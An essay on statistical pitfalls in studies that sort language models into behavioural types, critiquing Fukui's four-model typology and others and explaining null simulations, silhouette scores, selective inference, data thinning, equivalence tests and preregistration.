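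*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) shows how counting repeated measurements as separate cases makes significance easier to reach. With ten participants, a correlation has to exceed 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level. If the researcher measures each participant twice and treats the results as 20 cases, the threshold drops to 0.44, even though the study still has only ten participants.

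Fukui's figures contain a similar case. Across 413 runs, the correlation between echoing an instruction's vocabulary and VCAD was 0.185 (p < 0.001). Across the 24 combinations of model, format and language, the correlation was larger, at 0.256, but not statistically significant (p = 0.228). Fukui sensibly treats the second analysis as the main one. But the 24 combinations come from only four models, so a claim about language models in general shouldn't count them as 24 independent observations.

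The survey statistician Leslie Kish's design effect gives a rough idea of what the runs are worth for such a claim. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, states it as

DEFF = 1 + ρ(*n* − 1)

where *n* is the average number of observations per cluster and ρ is the correlation between observations in the same cluster. Here each model is a cluster. From Fukui's averages and standard deviations for English DD, ρ comes to about 0.82. The 281 English runs average about 70 per model, which gives a design effect of about 58. Dividing 281 by 58 leaves the equivalent of roughly five independent observations.

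Lin advises researchers who test fewer than five models to treat the results as descriptions of those models and not to generalise further. Even on panels of 11 to 20 models, according to *GYROval*, tests that should give false positives 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time.

Each of Fukui's types has only one member, so the data can't show whether a feature belongs to the type or to the model. Critical Internalization might be a way of processing ethical instructions, or just how Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B behaves. Fukui suggests that the types may reflect the developers' different approaches to alignment, but acknowledges that the models also differ in size, training data and architecture. Any property that differs across all four models would fit the types equally well.

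### Testing the boundaries

Fukui's averages and standard deviations are enough to run a *t*-test at each boundary and check whether neighbouring types differ reliably even for these four models. Each model has 60 runs per language, except Llama, which has 103 in Japanese and 101 in English.

| Boundary | Models compared | Metric | Japanese | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output Filter and Defensive Repetition | GPT-4o mini, Llama | VCAD | difference 0.176, *t* = 5.9 | difference 0.086, *t* = 4.1 |
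| Defensive Repetition and Critical Internalization | Llama, Qwen | DD | difference 30.8, *t* = 14.4 | difference 30.0, *t* = 20.3 |
| Critical Internalization and Principled Consistency | Qwen, Sonnet | VCAD | difference 0.119, *t* = 4.5 | difference 0.033, *t* = 1.6 |

The gap in raw DD between Llama and Qwen is too large to blame on noise. The weak boundary is the one between Qwen and Sonnet in English. Their VCAD averages are 0.365 and 0.398, with standard deviations of 0.122 and 0.106, so the standard error of the difference is

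√(0.122²/60 + 0.106²/60) ≈ 0.021

and *t* is 0.033/0.021, or about 1.6. The p-value is about 0.12. If the scores are roughly normal and the line between the types is at 0.375, 47% of Qwen's English runs would land on Sonnet's side and 41% of Sonnet's on Qwen's.

This boundary matters because Fukui relies on it after adjusting for length. With that adjustment, Fukui finds that Qwen matches or exceeds Sonnet on DD and ORI in English, and that VCAD is the main difference between the two types. Fukui does call the Principled Consistency label tentative, particularly for English.

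The standard deviations themselves are in some doubt. For Sonnet's English ORI, the standard deviation is 74.6 in the main results and 17.8 in the appendix, although the average is the same. The larger figure may describe individual agents and the smaller one averages over the ten agents in a run. If the VCAD figures also describe individual agents, *t* for Qwen and Sonnet in English could be as high as 5. The difference would then be reliable for these two models but still small, at about one more matching pair of turns in every thirty.

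### Consistency that always fits

Fukui's interpretation of VCAD depends on DD. Fukui treats high VCAD as principled consistency when DD is also high, and as formulaic repetition when DD is low. Fukui interprets Qwen's middling VCAD and high DD as deliberation that the model has not fully integrated, and GPT-4o mini's low scores on both as a filter reacting to surface features. Any VCAD score could have been given an interpretation under this scheme, so no consistency score could have counted against it.

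Fukui acknowledges the potential for circularity and suggests judging the typology as a composite, not as a set of independent claims. The problem remains, because the composite still doesn't rule out any outcome. A separate measure of repetition would help. If Llama's consistency is repetition, Llama's agents should reuse their own wording from turn to turn more than Sonnet's do, and the label would be wrong if they didn't.

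One transcript shows why such a check is needed. In the run where GPT-4o mini's agents discussed art supplies for all 15 turns, Fukui marks VCAD as high because the agents avoided every dilemma in the same way. But GPT-4o mini is supposed to be the type with low VCAD. The agents' repeated return to watercolours, regardless of the question, could also fairly be called defensive repetition, which is supposed to be Llama's type.

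### What cheap reruns add

Most of these problems are older than language models. AI experiments make them worse because researchers can try many different settings with little effort.

Vaccaro's catalogue of researcher degrees of freedom has seven categories. The four-model study involved choices in all of them.

| Category | Examples from Vaccaro's catalogue | In Fukui's study |
|---|---|---|
| Agent selection | Model family, version, temperature, token budget | Four models at temperature 0.9 |
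| Scaffolding and environment | Memory, tools, number and roles of agents | Ten agents who can write private monologues |
| Prompt engineering | Wording, examples, order of instructions | Four instruction formats plus a safety prompt |
| Experimental design | Tasks, stimuli, number of samples | One scenario, with 15 to 25 runs per condition and language |
| Response processing | Coding rules, refusals, retries | Keyword lists of 15 to 25 terms for each part of DD |
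| Analysis | Outcome measure, aggregation, tests, exclusions | Raw counts in the main results, adjusted counts in an appendix |
| Reporting | Which models, prompts and pilots to mention | Failed predictions listed with the successful ones |

If each of the seven categories had only three defensible options, there would already be 3^7, or 2,187, versions of the study. Vaccaro's anchoring demonstration had 2,430 combinations, 270 for each of its nine models. Someone who picked three of the models and one setting for everything else could have written 84 × 270, or 22,680, different papers from those results. It would also be easy to sort the nine models into "anchorers" and "resisters", but a different question or system prompt might well change which models belong in each group.

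*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) found similar variation in studies that use models to simulate survey respondents. Cummins repeated part of a published study with 66 alternative configurations. The correlation between the patterns of associations in the simulated and human answers ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. In a separate test of 252 configurations, those that matched people well on one criterion often did poorly on another, so a researcher could not simply find the best settings and keep them.

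Fukui plans to replace the keyword counts with classification by a language model, checked against human judgment. This would probably measure deliberation better than counting the word "but", but it would also require researchers to choose a model and a prompt. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) examined this kind of classification with 18 models, 37 tasks and 2,361 hypothesis tests. Some combination of model and prompt could produce a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no effect existed, and some combination could hide the effect in 98.1% of cases where there was one. Neither careful prompting nor high accuracy removed the risk.

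## Checking a typology on the data already in hand

Researchers can reject many weak typologies without collecting new data. The checks below run from the simplest to the most demanding, and if a typology fails an early one, researchers rarely need to run the later ones.

### Simulating data with no groups

The place to start is a null simulation. The researcher generates artificial data that resemble the real data but contain no groups, and sees whether the types appear anyway:

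1. Measure the average, spread and skew of each metric, and the correlations between metrics.
2. Generate at least 1,000 datasets of the same size, each from a single population with those features.
3. Sort each dataset by the same procedure as the real one, including the rule for choosing the number of types.
4. Count how often the resulting types are at least as distinct as the real ones.

If this happens often, the averages and correlations are enough to explain the types.

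*Clusters that are not there* (Toffalini, Gambarota and colleagues, 2024) tested two popular clustering methods on simulated data that contained no groups. In k-means, the researcher chooses the number of clusters, and each cluster has a centre. The algorithm assigns each case to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its cases, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. A Gaussian mixture model describes the data as several overlapping bell-shaped clouds. The study allowed from one to five clusters in each of 100 datasets, which had 700 cases and four measures each. The table shows how often each method found more than one cluster.

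| Simulated data | k-means | Gaussian mixture model |
|---|---|---|
| Measures correlated at 0.35, no skew | 100% | 5% |
| Measures uncorrelated, modest skew (0.5) | 1% | 48% |

When measures are correlated, the data points form an oval, and k-means splits it in half. A Gaussian mixture model can fit an oval with one component, but it needs several to fit a skewed shape.

The correlations can determine how many clusters appear. When the measures formed three strongly correlated pairs, k-means tended to find three, four or five clusters, and four became the most common result as the samples grew. New data from the same population would have the same correlations, so the four false clusters would probably appear again.

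Checking a method's assumptions after using it doesn't help. K-means assumes that measures are uncorrelated within each cluster. In one of the simulations, two measures correlated at 0.5 and there were no groups. K-means split the cases in two, and the correlation within each half was almost exactly zero, so the assumption falsely appeared to hold.

Anyone who ran these methods on Fukui's simulations would face both problems. DD and ORI both tend to rise with output length, so they tend to rise together. Some scores are also skewed. Llama's DD in Japanese averages 9.4 with a standard deviation of 12.5, and since a count can't fall below zero, a spread that wide requires a long upper tail.

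With only four models, though, a null simulation can't show much. It has to generate models and then the runs within each one, which requires an estimate of how the metrics correlate across models. For DD and VCAD in English, that correlation is about 0.6, but the 95% confidence interval extends from roughly −0.85 to 0.99. If the true correlation is zero, the four models will fall in four separate quadrants two-thirds of the time, but if it is close to 1, they will hardly ever do so.

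A clustering method can also miss groups that exist. Toffalini and colleagues simulated two groups that differed by half a standard deviation on all four measures. K-means found two clusters 16% of the time, and the mixture model did so 1% of the time.

### Silhouette scores and permutation tests

Papers that cluster models often report a silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are. For each case, *a* is the average distance to the other cases in its own cluster, and *b* is the average distance to the cases in the nearest other cluster. The case's score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of the two, and the clustering's score is the average over all cases. A score near 1 means the clusters are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means most cases are close to a boundary between clusters.

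Data without groups can still have a high silhouette score. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a researcher splits them into two groups at 0.5, the average silhouette is about 0.63. Researchers also can't use silhouette scores to conclude that there are no groups, because the calculation uses each point's average distance to the nearest other cluster, which doesn't exist when there is only one cluster.

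Otsuka (2025), in *Subjective Evaluation Profile Analysis of Science Fiction Short Stories*, relied on silhouette scores when clustering literary judgments. Six models each scored ten short stories in seven sessions, which gave 42 sets of scores. K-means had its highest silhouette score with four clusters (0.420), but Otsuka adopted five (0.418), partly because they were easier to interpret. The difference is too small to favor either number. Otsuka also wrote that 0.418 confirmed a "statistically significant cluster structure", but a silhouette score is not a significance test. To judge 0.418, a reader would need to know the silhouette score k-means gets on similar data without groups.

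Notebook LM also inflated the average silhouette because it gave identical scores in all seven sessions. If those seven sets of scores form their own cluster, each has a perfect silhouette of 1, and the other 35 average only 0.30.

A permutation test seems to supply the missing comparison. The researcher shuffles the data many times to break up any real pattern and counts how often the shuffled data score as well as the original. In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) used one to defend a grouping of test questions and tasks based mainly on which of 18 models failed each one. The main analysis sorted 1,253 hard tasks into 25 groups with a silhouette score of 0.119, and a rerun produced 23 groups with a score of 0.140. Saban then shuffled each model's results across tasks 1,000 times. The shuffled datasets had an average score of −0.085, and none reached 0.140.

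Saban, however, kept the original group labels instead of clustering the shuffled data again. The algorithm had drawn those labels to fit the original data, so they were bound to fit shuffled data worse. For example, shuffling the evenly spread scores but keeping the old labels lowers the silhouette to about zero, which makes the original 0.63 look highly significant. Cutting the shuffled scores at 0.5 again gives a silhouette of exactly 0.63 every time. Saban's test therefore rules out only that the labels are unrelated to the data, which was never likely. Saban kept the labels fixed to save computing time and expected that clustering again would not change the conclusion. That expectation may be right, but the test can't confirm it.

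Even with clustering repeated after each shuffle, the test can't distinguish clusters from tasks that lie on a smooth scale from easy to hard. Shuffling each model's results separately destroys all correlations between models, including those that arise because some tasks are hard for nearly every model. A significant result would show only that the models don't fail independently. Ruling out a smooth scale requires simulated data that keep the correlations.

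### Changing the metrics, scales and cut-offs

The next check is to repeat the sorting with other defensible choices and see which models stay together. One easily overlooked choice is the scale of each metric. Suppose someone ran k-means on Fukui's raw English averages. Qwen and Sonnet differ by 142.7 on ORI, 4.5 on DD and 0.033 on VCAD. K-means uses squared distances, so ORI would account for 99.9% of the squared distance between them and VCAD for practically none. Dividing each metric by its standard deviation would give the three comparable weight.

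Fukui's correction for output length is a good example of this kind of check. In English, it moves Qwen ahead of Sonnet on both DD and ORI. The standard deviations in Fukui's appendix give *t* values of about 39 for DD and 12 for ORI, so noise is not a plausible explanation.

The same figures strengthen a different comparison, between GPT-4o mini and Qwen. Length does not explain the gap between them in the words that DD counts, whatever those words measure, because Qwen used nearly ten times as many while both models wrote almost the same amount in English, about 44,500 characters per agent for GPT-4o mini and 45,100 for Qwen.

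This check can't be done with Llama's logs, and Fukui acknowledges that Llama's very low ORI in Japanese may be partly due to shorter replies. The boundary between Defensive Repetition and its neighbouring types therefore has not been checked for the effect of reply length in either language.

Researchers can also move the cut-offs. Lee and Park (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, sorted 23 models into four tiers by how similar a model's repeated answers were and how often it changed its decision after seeing its own earlier answer. They placed the cut-offs near gaps in the observed scores and said so. When they moved the similarity cut-offs (0.95 and 0.97) by about 0.01, one or two models changed tier.

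This means that most of the assignments don't depend on the exact cut-off. Lee and Park add that the four-tier structure survived, but it would have survived whether or not the models form groups, because any two cut-offs on similarity and one on decision changes, combined by the same rules, define four tiers. Lee and Park treat the tiers as a description of these models, and the check doesn't support a broader claim.

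Replacing a metric is usually a harder test than moving a cut-off. The similarity measure depends on a second, smaller language model that converts each answer into a list of numbers. Lee and Park had found that a structured prompt made answers more consistent, but the effect disappeared when they used a different converter (*p* = 0.844). The new converter rated nearly all the Korean answers as very similar, and they plausibly attribute the result to its poor handling of Korean. But cut-offs of 0.95 and 0.97 would mean something quite different with that converter, so the tiers also depend on which converter is used.

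The number of groups can be just as sensitive. Saban grouped tasks by their wording as well as their pattern of failures, and the number of groups ranged from 8 to 25 depending on how much weight the wording was given. The version with 25 groups had a silhouette score of 0.119. Another version had 14 groups and a score of 0.28, but it left 24% of the tasks unsorted. When results vary this much, it is more informative to report how often each pair of tasks or models lands in the same group across all the versions than to defend one number of groups.

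### Leaving out whole models

A typology of models should not depend on any single model. To check this, the researcher removes every run of one model, repeats the whole procedure on the rest, including choosing the cut-offs and the number of types, and then assigns the removed model to one of the new types. The researcher does this for each model in turn and compares the results with the original typology.

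A test that holds out runs is much easier to pass than one that holds out models. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven psychological questionnaires, five times each in Chinese and English. A classifier trained on all but one of the runs identified which model had produced the remaining run about 84% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. When they trained the classifier on one language and tested it on the other, the best accuracies were 73% and 78%.

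So the nine models are recognisable, even across languages, but they might not fall into groups, just as people have recognisable faces without belonging to a few types of face. Shao and colleagues also clustered the models and found the two Claude models closest together and the two Gemini models far apart. Leaving out runs can't show whether that arrangement would hold if a model were left out.

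Saban did leave out whole models, removing each of the 18 in turn and regrouping the tasks using the other 17. Saban then used the new groups to choose 50 tasks for finding the removed model's weaknesses. The resulting ranking of weaknesses agreed well with the full ranking, with a Kendall's tau of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). Choosing 50 tasks at random gave 0.34, and balancing them across the original benchmarks gave 0.64. With 100 tasks, balancing across benchmarks did slightly better than using the new groups, at 0.76 against 0.74.

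This is much stronger evidence than the permutation test, because groups that reflected only the quirks of 17 models would not have helped with the eighteenth. But a removed model could still influence the groups, because Saban had used all 18 models to compare weightings and four of them to decide which tasks counted as hard. The groups are also groups of tasks, so the result is not evidence about whether models fall into distinct types.

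This check can't work on Fukui's typology because each type has only one member. Removing Sonnet, for example, leaves no other model in Principled Consistency to compare it with. The check requires at least two models per type, and preferably several from different developers.

### Testing differences after clustering

An ordinary test of the difference between two clusters is double dipping, because it uses the same data that defined the clusters. Splitting the sample does not fix this. Gao and colleagues found clusters in one half of a sample of pure noise and tested the difference in the other half. They still got false positives, because they had assigned the cases in the second half to clusters using the same scores they then tested.

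Splitting each model's runs avoids this problem, since a run's model is known in advance. A researcher could sort the models into types using half of each model's runs and compare the types using the other half. But because the same models appear in both halves, a significant difference would show only that the models in one type really do score higher than those in the other. That would also be true if the models were spread evenly along a scale.

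Selective inference is a way to test clusters on the data that produced them. The idea is to compare the observed difference only with differences that would have led to the same clusters. In the version for k-means by Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, the steps are roughly these:

1. Cluster the data, choose two clusters, and measure the distance *d* between their averages.
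2. Move the two clusters closer together or further apart on paper, and leave everything else unchanged.
3. Work out which distances would make the algorithm produce the same clusters again. Call this set *S*.
4. Calculate how likely a distance of at least *d* would be if the true averages were equal, counting only distances in *S*.

In symbols,

*p* = P(*φ* ≥ *d* | *φ* ∈ *S*)

where *φ* is the distance that chance alone would produce. In one of Chen and Witten's examples, with 30 points drawn from three real groups, *d* was 4.37 and k-means returned the same clusters at any distance above 3.59. If each cluster has ten points, the ordinary *p*-value is about 2 × 10^−21 and the selective one is about 2 × 10^−7. The evidence is far weaker than it first appeared but still overwhelming, as it should be when the groups are real. In pure noise the clusters usually touch, so *d* is only a little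 larger than the smallest distance in *S*, and *p* is unremarkable.

The basic method assumes normally distributed data with a known variance, independent cases, and uncorrelated metrics. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (Chen and Gao, 2023) allows correlated metrics and tests one metric at a time, which would help show whether two types differ in consistency or only in deliberation. Four types make six pairs, and *Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering* (2024) handles several pairs at once. *Conditional Selective Inference for the Selected Groups in Panel Data* (2025) extends the approach to individuals observed repeatedly, which is closer to the case of models with many runs.

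None of these methods works for a typology drawn up by eye. To find *S*, the researcher has to know what the sorting procedure would have done with slightly different data. A computer can work that out for k-means, but nobody can say which metrics and cut-offs Fukui would have chosen after reading slightly different transcripts. Even when an algorithm did the clustering, the *p*-value doesn't account for a metric or number of clusters that the researcher chose after looking at the data.

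Data thinning takes another route. Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2023), in *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions*, split every observation in two instead of dividing the observations into two sets. For a keyword count such as DD, the procedure is simple:

1. Toss a coin for each keyword in a run, and put the keyword in pile A or pile B.
2. Find the clusters using only the counts in pile A.
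3. Keep each run in its cluster, and test the differences using only the counts in pile B.

Every run appears in both piles, so the researcher doesn't have to assign new cases to clusters. If the original count follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent events that occur at a steady rate, the two piles are statistically independent, so chance patterns in pile A have no effect on pile B.

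Keyword counts may not follow a Poisson distribution, which has a variance equal to its average. The variance of Sonnet's DD in English is nearly five times its average. Some of the excess may come from real differences between runs, such as the instruction format, and some from agents repeating themselves and copying each other. If all of it came from repetition and copying, the two piles would correlate at about 0.65, and the test would again find differences too easily. Neufeld and colleagues show that the same thing happens with normally distributed data when the researcher assumes too small a variance. They also note that their method can't split a single categorical outcome, so it offers no direct way to thin the value labels from which Fukui calculates VCAD.

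Selective inference and data thinning both test whether clusters have different averages, not whether there is a gap between them. If models vary along a smooth scale, those at the top still have a higher average than those at the bottom, and a valid test with enough data will detect the difference. These tests rule out noise as the explanation, but only a comparison with ungrouped data, as in the null simulation, can provide evidence on whether the models form distinct kinds.

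A typology that passes every check is worth testing on models the researchers have not seen. It remains unconfirmed because the researchers chose what to measure after reading the output, and reanalyzing that output cannot show how well their choices would have worked on other models.

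## Writing predictions that could turn out wrong

Exploratory findings are often too vague to fail. Fukui's central claim, for example, is that models with high DD respond in opposite ways to reasons and to virtue language. Anyone who wants to test it has to settle several questions that the claim leaves open:

1. Which models does it cover? Fukui's figures imply that Sonnet scored 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations higher on the Dissociation Index with the reasoned norm than with the virtue instruction. For Qwen, which also has high DD, the gap was less than 0.2, much like GPT-4o mini's. The data therefore suggest a prediction about Principled Consistency, Sonnet's type, and not about high-DD models in general.
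2. What does "opposite" mean? It could mean that reasons raise the index above the control condition and virtue language lowers it, or only that the index is higher with reasons than with virtue language. The weaker version needs just two conditions.
3. Could something duller explain the gap? The reasoned norm tells agents to avoid sexual topics, and the virtue instruction never mentions them. Since sexual language lowers the index, a model that simply does as it is told could produce the gap. A better test would also look at the share of private monologue, which neither instruction mentions.
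4. How big should the gap be? Sonnet's was 1.5 points in Japanese and 1.4 in English. With 15 runs per condition, *t* is only 2.0 and 2.1, and Fukui singled out the highest and lowest of four averages. The true gap is probably smaller.
5. What result would count against the claim?

### Directional, interval and equivalence predictions

A directional prediction specifies which of two quantities will be larger. An interval prediction gives a range for the difference, and an equivalence prediction is that the difference will be too small to matter.

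Their chance rates depend on how much models vary. Suppose that the true gap between the two instructions averages zero across models, with a standard deviation of 1 point, which is not far from the spread among Fukui's four. With enough runs to measure the gap precisely, someone who knew nothing about the model would succeed this often:

| Prediction | Example | Chance rate | What a failure teaches |
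|---|---|---|---|
| Directional | Above 0 | 50% | The gap is absent or reversed |
| Directional with a minimum | Above 0.7 | 24% | The gap is too small to count, or reversed |
| Interval | Between 1 and 2 | 14% | The researcher expected too much or too little |
| Equivalence, wide margin | Between −0.7 and 0.7 | 52% | The instructions differ by a lot |
| Equivalence, narrow margin | Between −0.2 and 0.2 | 16% | The instructions differ by more than a trifle |

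If the gap turned out to be 0.4, the directional prediction would succeed and the interval prediction would fail. The failure would be more useful because it would show that the original study had exaggerated the effect. An equivalence prediction with a wide margin has at most an even chance of failing, even though it sounds demanding.

### Meehl's argument

The psychologist Paul Meehl thought that directional predictions were a poor way to test theories. In *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967), he started by observing that two groups of people almost never have exactly the same average on anything. Even a father's religion and a child's speed at naming colours are probably related a little, through social class, vocabulary and much else. Meehl and David Lykken had data on more than 55,000 Minnesota high school seniors, covering 45 variables such as birth order, club membership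 and interest in woodworking. Of the 990 possible pairs of variables, 91% were significantly related.

If nearly every difference is real, a large enough study will almost always find one, and a theory with no merit will predict its direction correctly about half the time. Meehl complained that better measurements make theories easier to confirm in psychology but harder in physics, where theories often predict a number. Psychologists later called these pervasive small relationships the "crud factor". *Crud (Re)Defined* (Orben and Lakens, 2020) reports that researchers often invoke it to dismiss effects that are statistically significant but tiny.

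Language models probably have plenty of crud too. Any change to a prompt alters the probabilities of the words that follow, so a difference of exactly zero would be surprising. Because runs are cheap, a researcher can easily collect enough to detect tiny differences. Suppose that true differences between two prompts vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, measured in standard deviations of the scores, and a researcher guesses the direction at random. The table shows the chance of a significant result in the guessed direction, using a one-sided test at the 5% level.

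| Runs per condition | Difference above zero | Difference above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7% | 3% |
| 100 | 17% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 36% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 45% | 13% |

As the number of runs increases, the middle column approaches 50%. The last column never exceeds 16%, because only 16% of the true differences are that large.

### The smallest effect that counts

The remedy is to decide in advance on the smallest effect that would matter. Doctors do this when they test treatments for back pain. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of a 100 mm pain scale, where patients start to report feeling slightly better after a change of 9 mm. A drug that reliably improved the average score by 2 mm would have a real effect, but one too small for patients to notice.

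The same number can be used to test for the absence of a meaningful effect. As the primer *Equivalence Tests* explains, a researcher can call two conditions equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. Narrow margins require a lot of data. With a margin of 0.1 standard deviations, an 80% chance of showing equivalence requires about 1,700 observations per condition, even if the true difference is zero. Most psychologists can't collect that much data, but language model runs are often cheap enough to make equivalence tests practical, even though cheap runs undermine directional tests.

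*NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, shows that a difference can be statistically significant and still pass an equivalence test. Four of 12 models had a significant difference in accuracy between the languages, but the difference was never more than 4.8 percentage points, and all 12 passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points.

Researchers have justified their margins in several ways. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 percentage points to compare the weaker models with each other, because the gap between them and the stronger models is 30 to 48 points. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) allows 3 points on a 100-point scale, which is less than the typical disagreement between human raters, and also reports results for margins of 5 and 7. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), with over 11,000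 paired trials, sets no margin and instead reports the narrowest one that the data support. This describes a result well, but it can't settle whether a prediction failed.

A margin chosen after seeing the results has little value as a test, because a researcher can always find one wide enough to fit them. In *PRISM* (2026), all five comparisons fell within 7 percentage points, a margin that a reviewer suggested after the main results were in. The paper rightly labels this analysis exploratory.

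One reasonable defence of directional predictions is that theories of how language models behave are too new to predict exact effects, such as virtue language lowering an index by 1.4 points. Gelman (2026), in *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and*, accepts Meehl's diagnosis but doesn't want social scientists to imitate physics, because precise models of human behaviour are gross simplifications. One reader replied that a directional prediction can still be useful if it rules out something people had thought likely. Swoyer (1975) also pointed out that theories in physics need not predict exact values.

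This defence justifies not predicting exact numbers, but it doesn't justify omitting a minimum effect size, which requires only a judgment about what would matter. Fukui's prediction that ethical instructions would increase dissociation gave only a direction, but it contradicted a common assumption that such instructions help. If it had included a minimum size, it would have been a good prediction for a young field.

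### Levels and relations

Researchers can predict a level, meaning whether a model will score high or low on a metric. They can also predict a relation, meaning how one thing will change with another, such as how a model's index will change when the instruction includes reasons.

Fukui defines the four types by levels of DD, VCAD and ORI, so predictions about those levels can't test the types. For example, a prediction that the next Principled Consistency model will have high DD can't fail, because a model without high DD wouldn't be classified as that type. Predictions about levels can still test other claims. Predicting that Sonnet will score high again tests whether the metric is stable, and predicting that Anthropic's next model will score high tests a claim about the developer.

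A predicted relation can turn out wrong because it isn't part of the type's definition. If a new model scores high on all three metrics but responds the same way to reasons and virtue language, then Sonnet's different response to the two isn't a feature of the type. The relation also has to be absent in some other type. If every model scored higher with reasons than with virtue language, knowing a model's type wouldn't help predict that difference.

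A prediction can also be about how the metrics relate to each other. With two levels each for DD and ORI and three for VCAD, there are 12 possible profiles, and Fukui's types use only four. A prediction that new models will fit one of those four could fail. But in all four, DD and ORI are either both high or both low, and both rise with output length, so a success might only show that some models write more than others.

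Nine of Fukui's 12 recorded predictions were about levels, and eight of those came true. The other three, which were about relations, all failed.

### The predictions in The Shibboleth Effect

In *The Shibboleth Effect*, Mehmetcik (2026) had six models play out a maritime crisis based on disputes in the eastern Mediterranean. They played ten games in English and ten in Turkish, and another model scored each public statement from 0 to 1 for coercive rhetoric and for willingness to concede. Mehmetcik then proposed three types, described them as post hoc, and made a prediction for each.

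| Type | Model | Coercion in English / Turkish | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shibboleth-Susceptible | Llama-4 | 0.645 / 0.765 | Same direction in Arabic and Mandarin |
| Alignment-Invariant | GPT-4o | 0.505 / 0.520 | Null or negligible effects in other languages |
| Reversal | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.480 / 0.185 | Same direction in Arabic and Mandarin |
| Reversal | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.870 / 0.755 | Same direction in Arabic and Mandarin |

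These predictions could fail, because the types are based on results in Turkish and the tests would use other languages. But the predictions all concern the same models the types were based on. If Llama-4 were also more coercive in Arabic, that would be evidence that Llama-4 has a stable habit, but not that it belongs to a broader type of model. Each model also played only one country or institution, so the habit might come from the role. Llama-4, for instance, always played the country that stood in for Greece.

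Mehmetcik provides a basis for a better prediction. The models that reversed tend to rank higher on Turkish-language benchmarks than Llama-4 does. A researcher could predict that new models above a stated rank will be less coercive in Turkish than those below it, and rotate the roles when testing this.

The prediction for GPT-4o has a different problem. Mehmetcik measures effects with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a randomly chosen Turkish game scores higher than a randomly chosen English one, minus the chance that it scores lower. Delta runs from −1 to 1, and Mehmetcik calls anything within 0.147 of zero negligible. With ten games per language, delta would fall outside the negligible range more than half the time even if language made no difference.

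A prediction of "null" is too easy to fulfil if null means only that the result isn't significant. Mehmetcik calculates that the study had only an 18% chance of detecting a medium effect of 0.38 after correcting for multiple tests. A model with such an effect would therefore be counted as null 82% of the time, and running fewer games would raise that figure. Mehmetcik recognises this and calls GPT-4o's result inconclusive.

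An equivalence test with the obvious margin, 0.147, would need about 265 games per language to have an 80% chance of confirming a true absence of effect. Mehmetcik suggests 25 games, which would support a margin no narrower than about 0.48. That is enough to distinguish GPT-4o from Llama-4, whose delta was 0.80, but not to show that GPT-4o's shift is negligible, because Mehmetcik counts any delta of 0.474 or more as large. Researchers also disagree about what "negligible" means. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) applies the word to deltas up to 0.2.

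Setting the margin on the coercion scale itself would be simpler. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation* does something similar for a different score, allowing 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about half a category. Mehmetcik's scoring guide has anchors 0.25 apart, so half a step would be 0.125. But that is more than Llama-4's "large" shift of 0.120, so it could make Llama-4 invariant too. The margin has to be well below the shifts that define the other types, the smallest of which is 0.115, so 0.05 would do. If scores vary between games about as much as Mehmetcik's figures imply, 30 games per language would give roughly an 80% chance of confirming that GPT-4o doesn't shift.

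The prediction should also name its metric. GPT-4o's willingness to concede dropped from 0.390 in English to 0.330 in Turkish, which Mehmetcik classifies as a medium effect.

### What the researcher has to fix

Even a prediction with a margin can be made to fit the results if the researcher leaves the procedure open. Vaccaro's template calls for the exact model version, such as gpt-4-0125-preview rather than just "GPT-4". An earlier version of Mehmetcik's wargame used GPT-5.5 and the later one used GPT-4o. GPT-5.5 became much more coercive in Turkish, with a delta of 0.846. The earlier study also had a different design, so the model may not fully explain the difference in results. Still, a researcher who had made a prediction about "GPT" could have counted either result as a success.

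A preregistration should include the prompts word for word, including system messages and examples, and it helps to have someone check them first. *Qistas* (Alseelawi and Aljumaily, 2026), a preregistered protocol for testing how fairly models treat different groups in Iraq, describes a review of 58 draft test items before they were given to any model. Of the 25 groups of items, 24 failed at least one check. Some prompts revealed what they were meant to test.

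The settings include temperature, token limits, timeouts and the number of retries. Vaccaro also asks for rules on malformed or refused replies, which a researcher could otherwise exclude, retry or count as a separate category. Mehmetcik excluded 14 of 600 statements because the provider returned nothing or the request hit a rate limit. If a provider blocks threatening messages by returning nothing, excluding them would remove the most coercive statements.

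If a model does the scoring, researchers also need to set its version and prompt in advance, along with a rule for replies it refuses to score. Mehmetcik used one version of GPT-4o to judge statements by several models, including another version of GPT-4o, and no human checked the scores for these games. Alseelawi and Aljumaily rule out model judges for questions of value.

Researchers must also record what counts as failure and what counts as inconclusive. Alseelawi and Aljumaily calculated in advance the smallest effect each of their main tests could detect, and will report it beside any null result. They had planned to use 30 pairs of matched requests to test whether a model refuses requests about one group more than another. They found that, with 30 pairs, the test would detect a difference only if the refused request concerned the same group in at least about 91% of the pairs where the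 model refused just one request. With 50 pairs, the figure is 84%.

The last item is the pilot history, which in Vaccaro's template includes whether early results shaped the hypotheses. Vaccaro also allows staged plans with rules written beforehand, such as a rule to add 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy is below 20%.

Hofman and colleagues designed an earlier template for predictive models, with two forms. Researchers fill in the first before training, recording the question, outcome, data and metrics. They fill in the second before they use the test data, recording the finished model and any changes of plan. The same division would suit behavioural studies, with one form before the pilot and another before the confirmatory runs.

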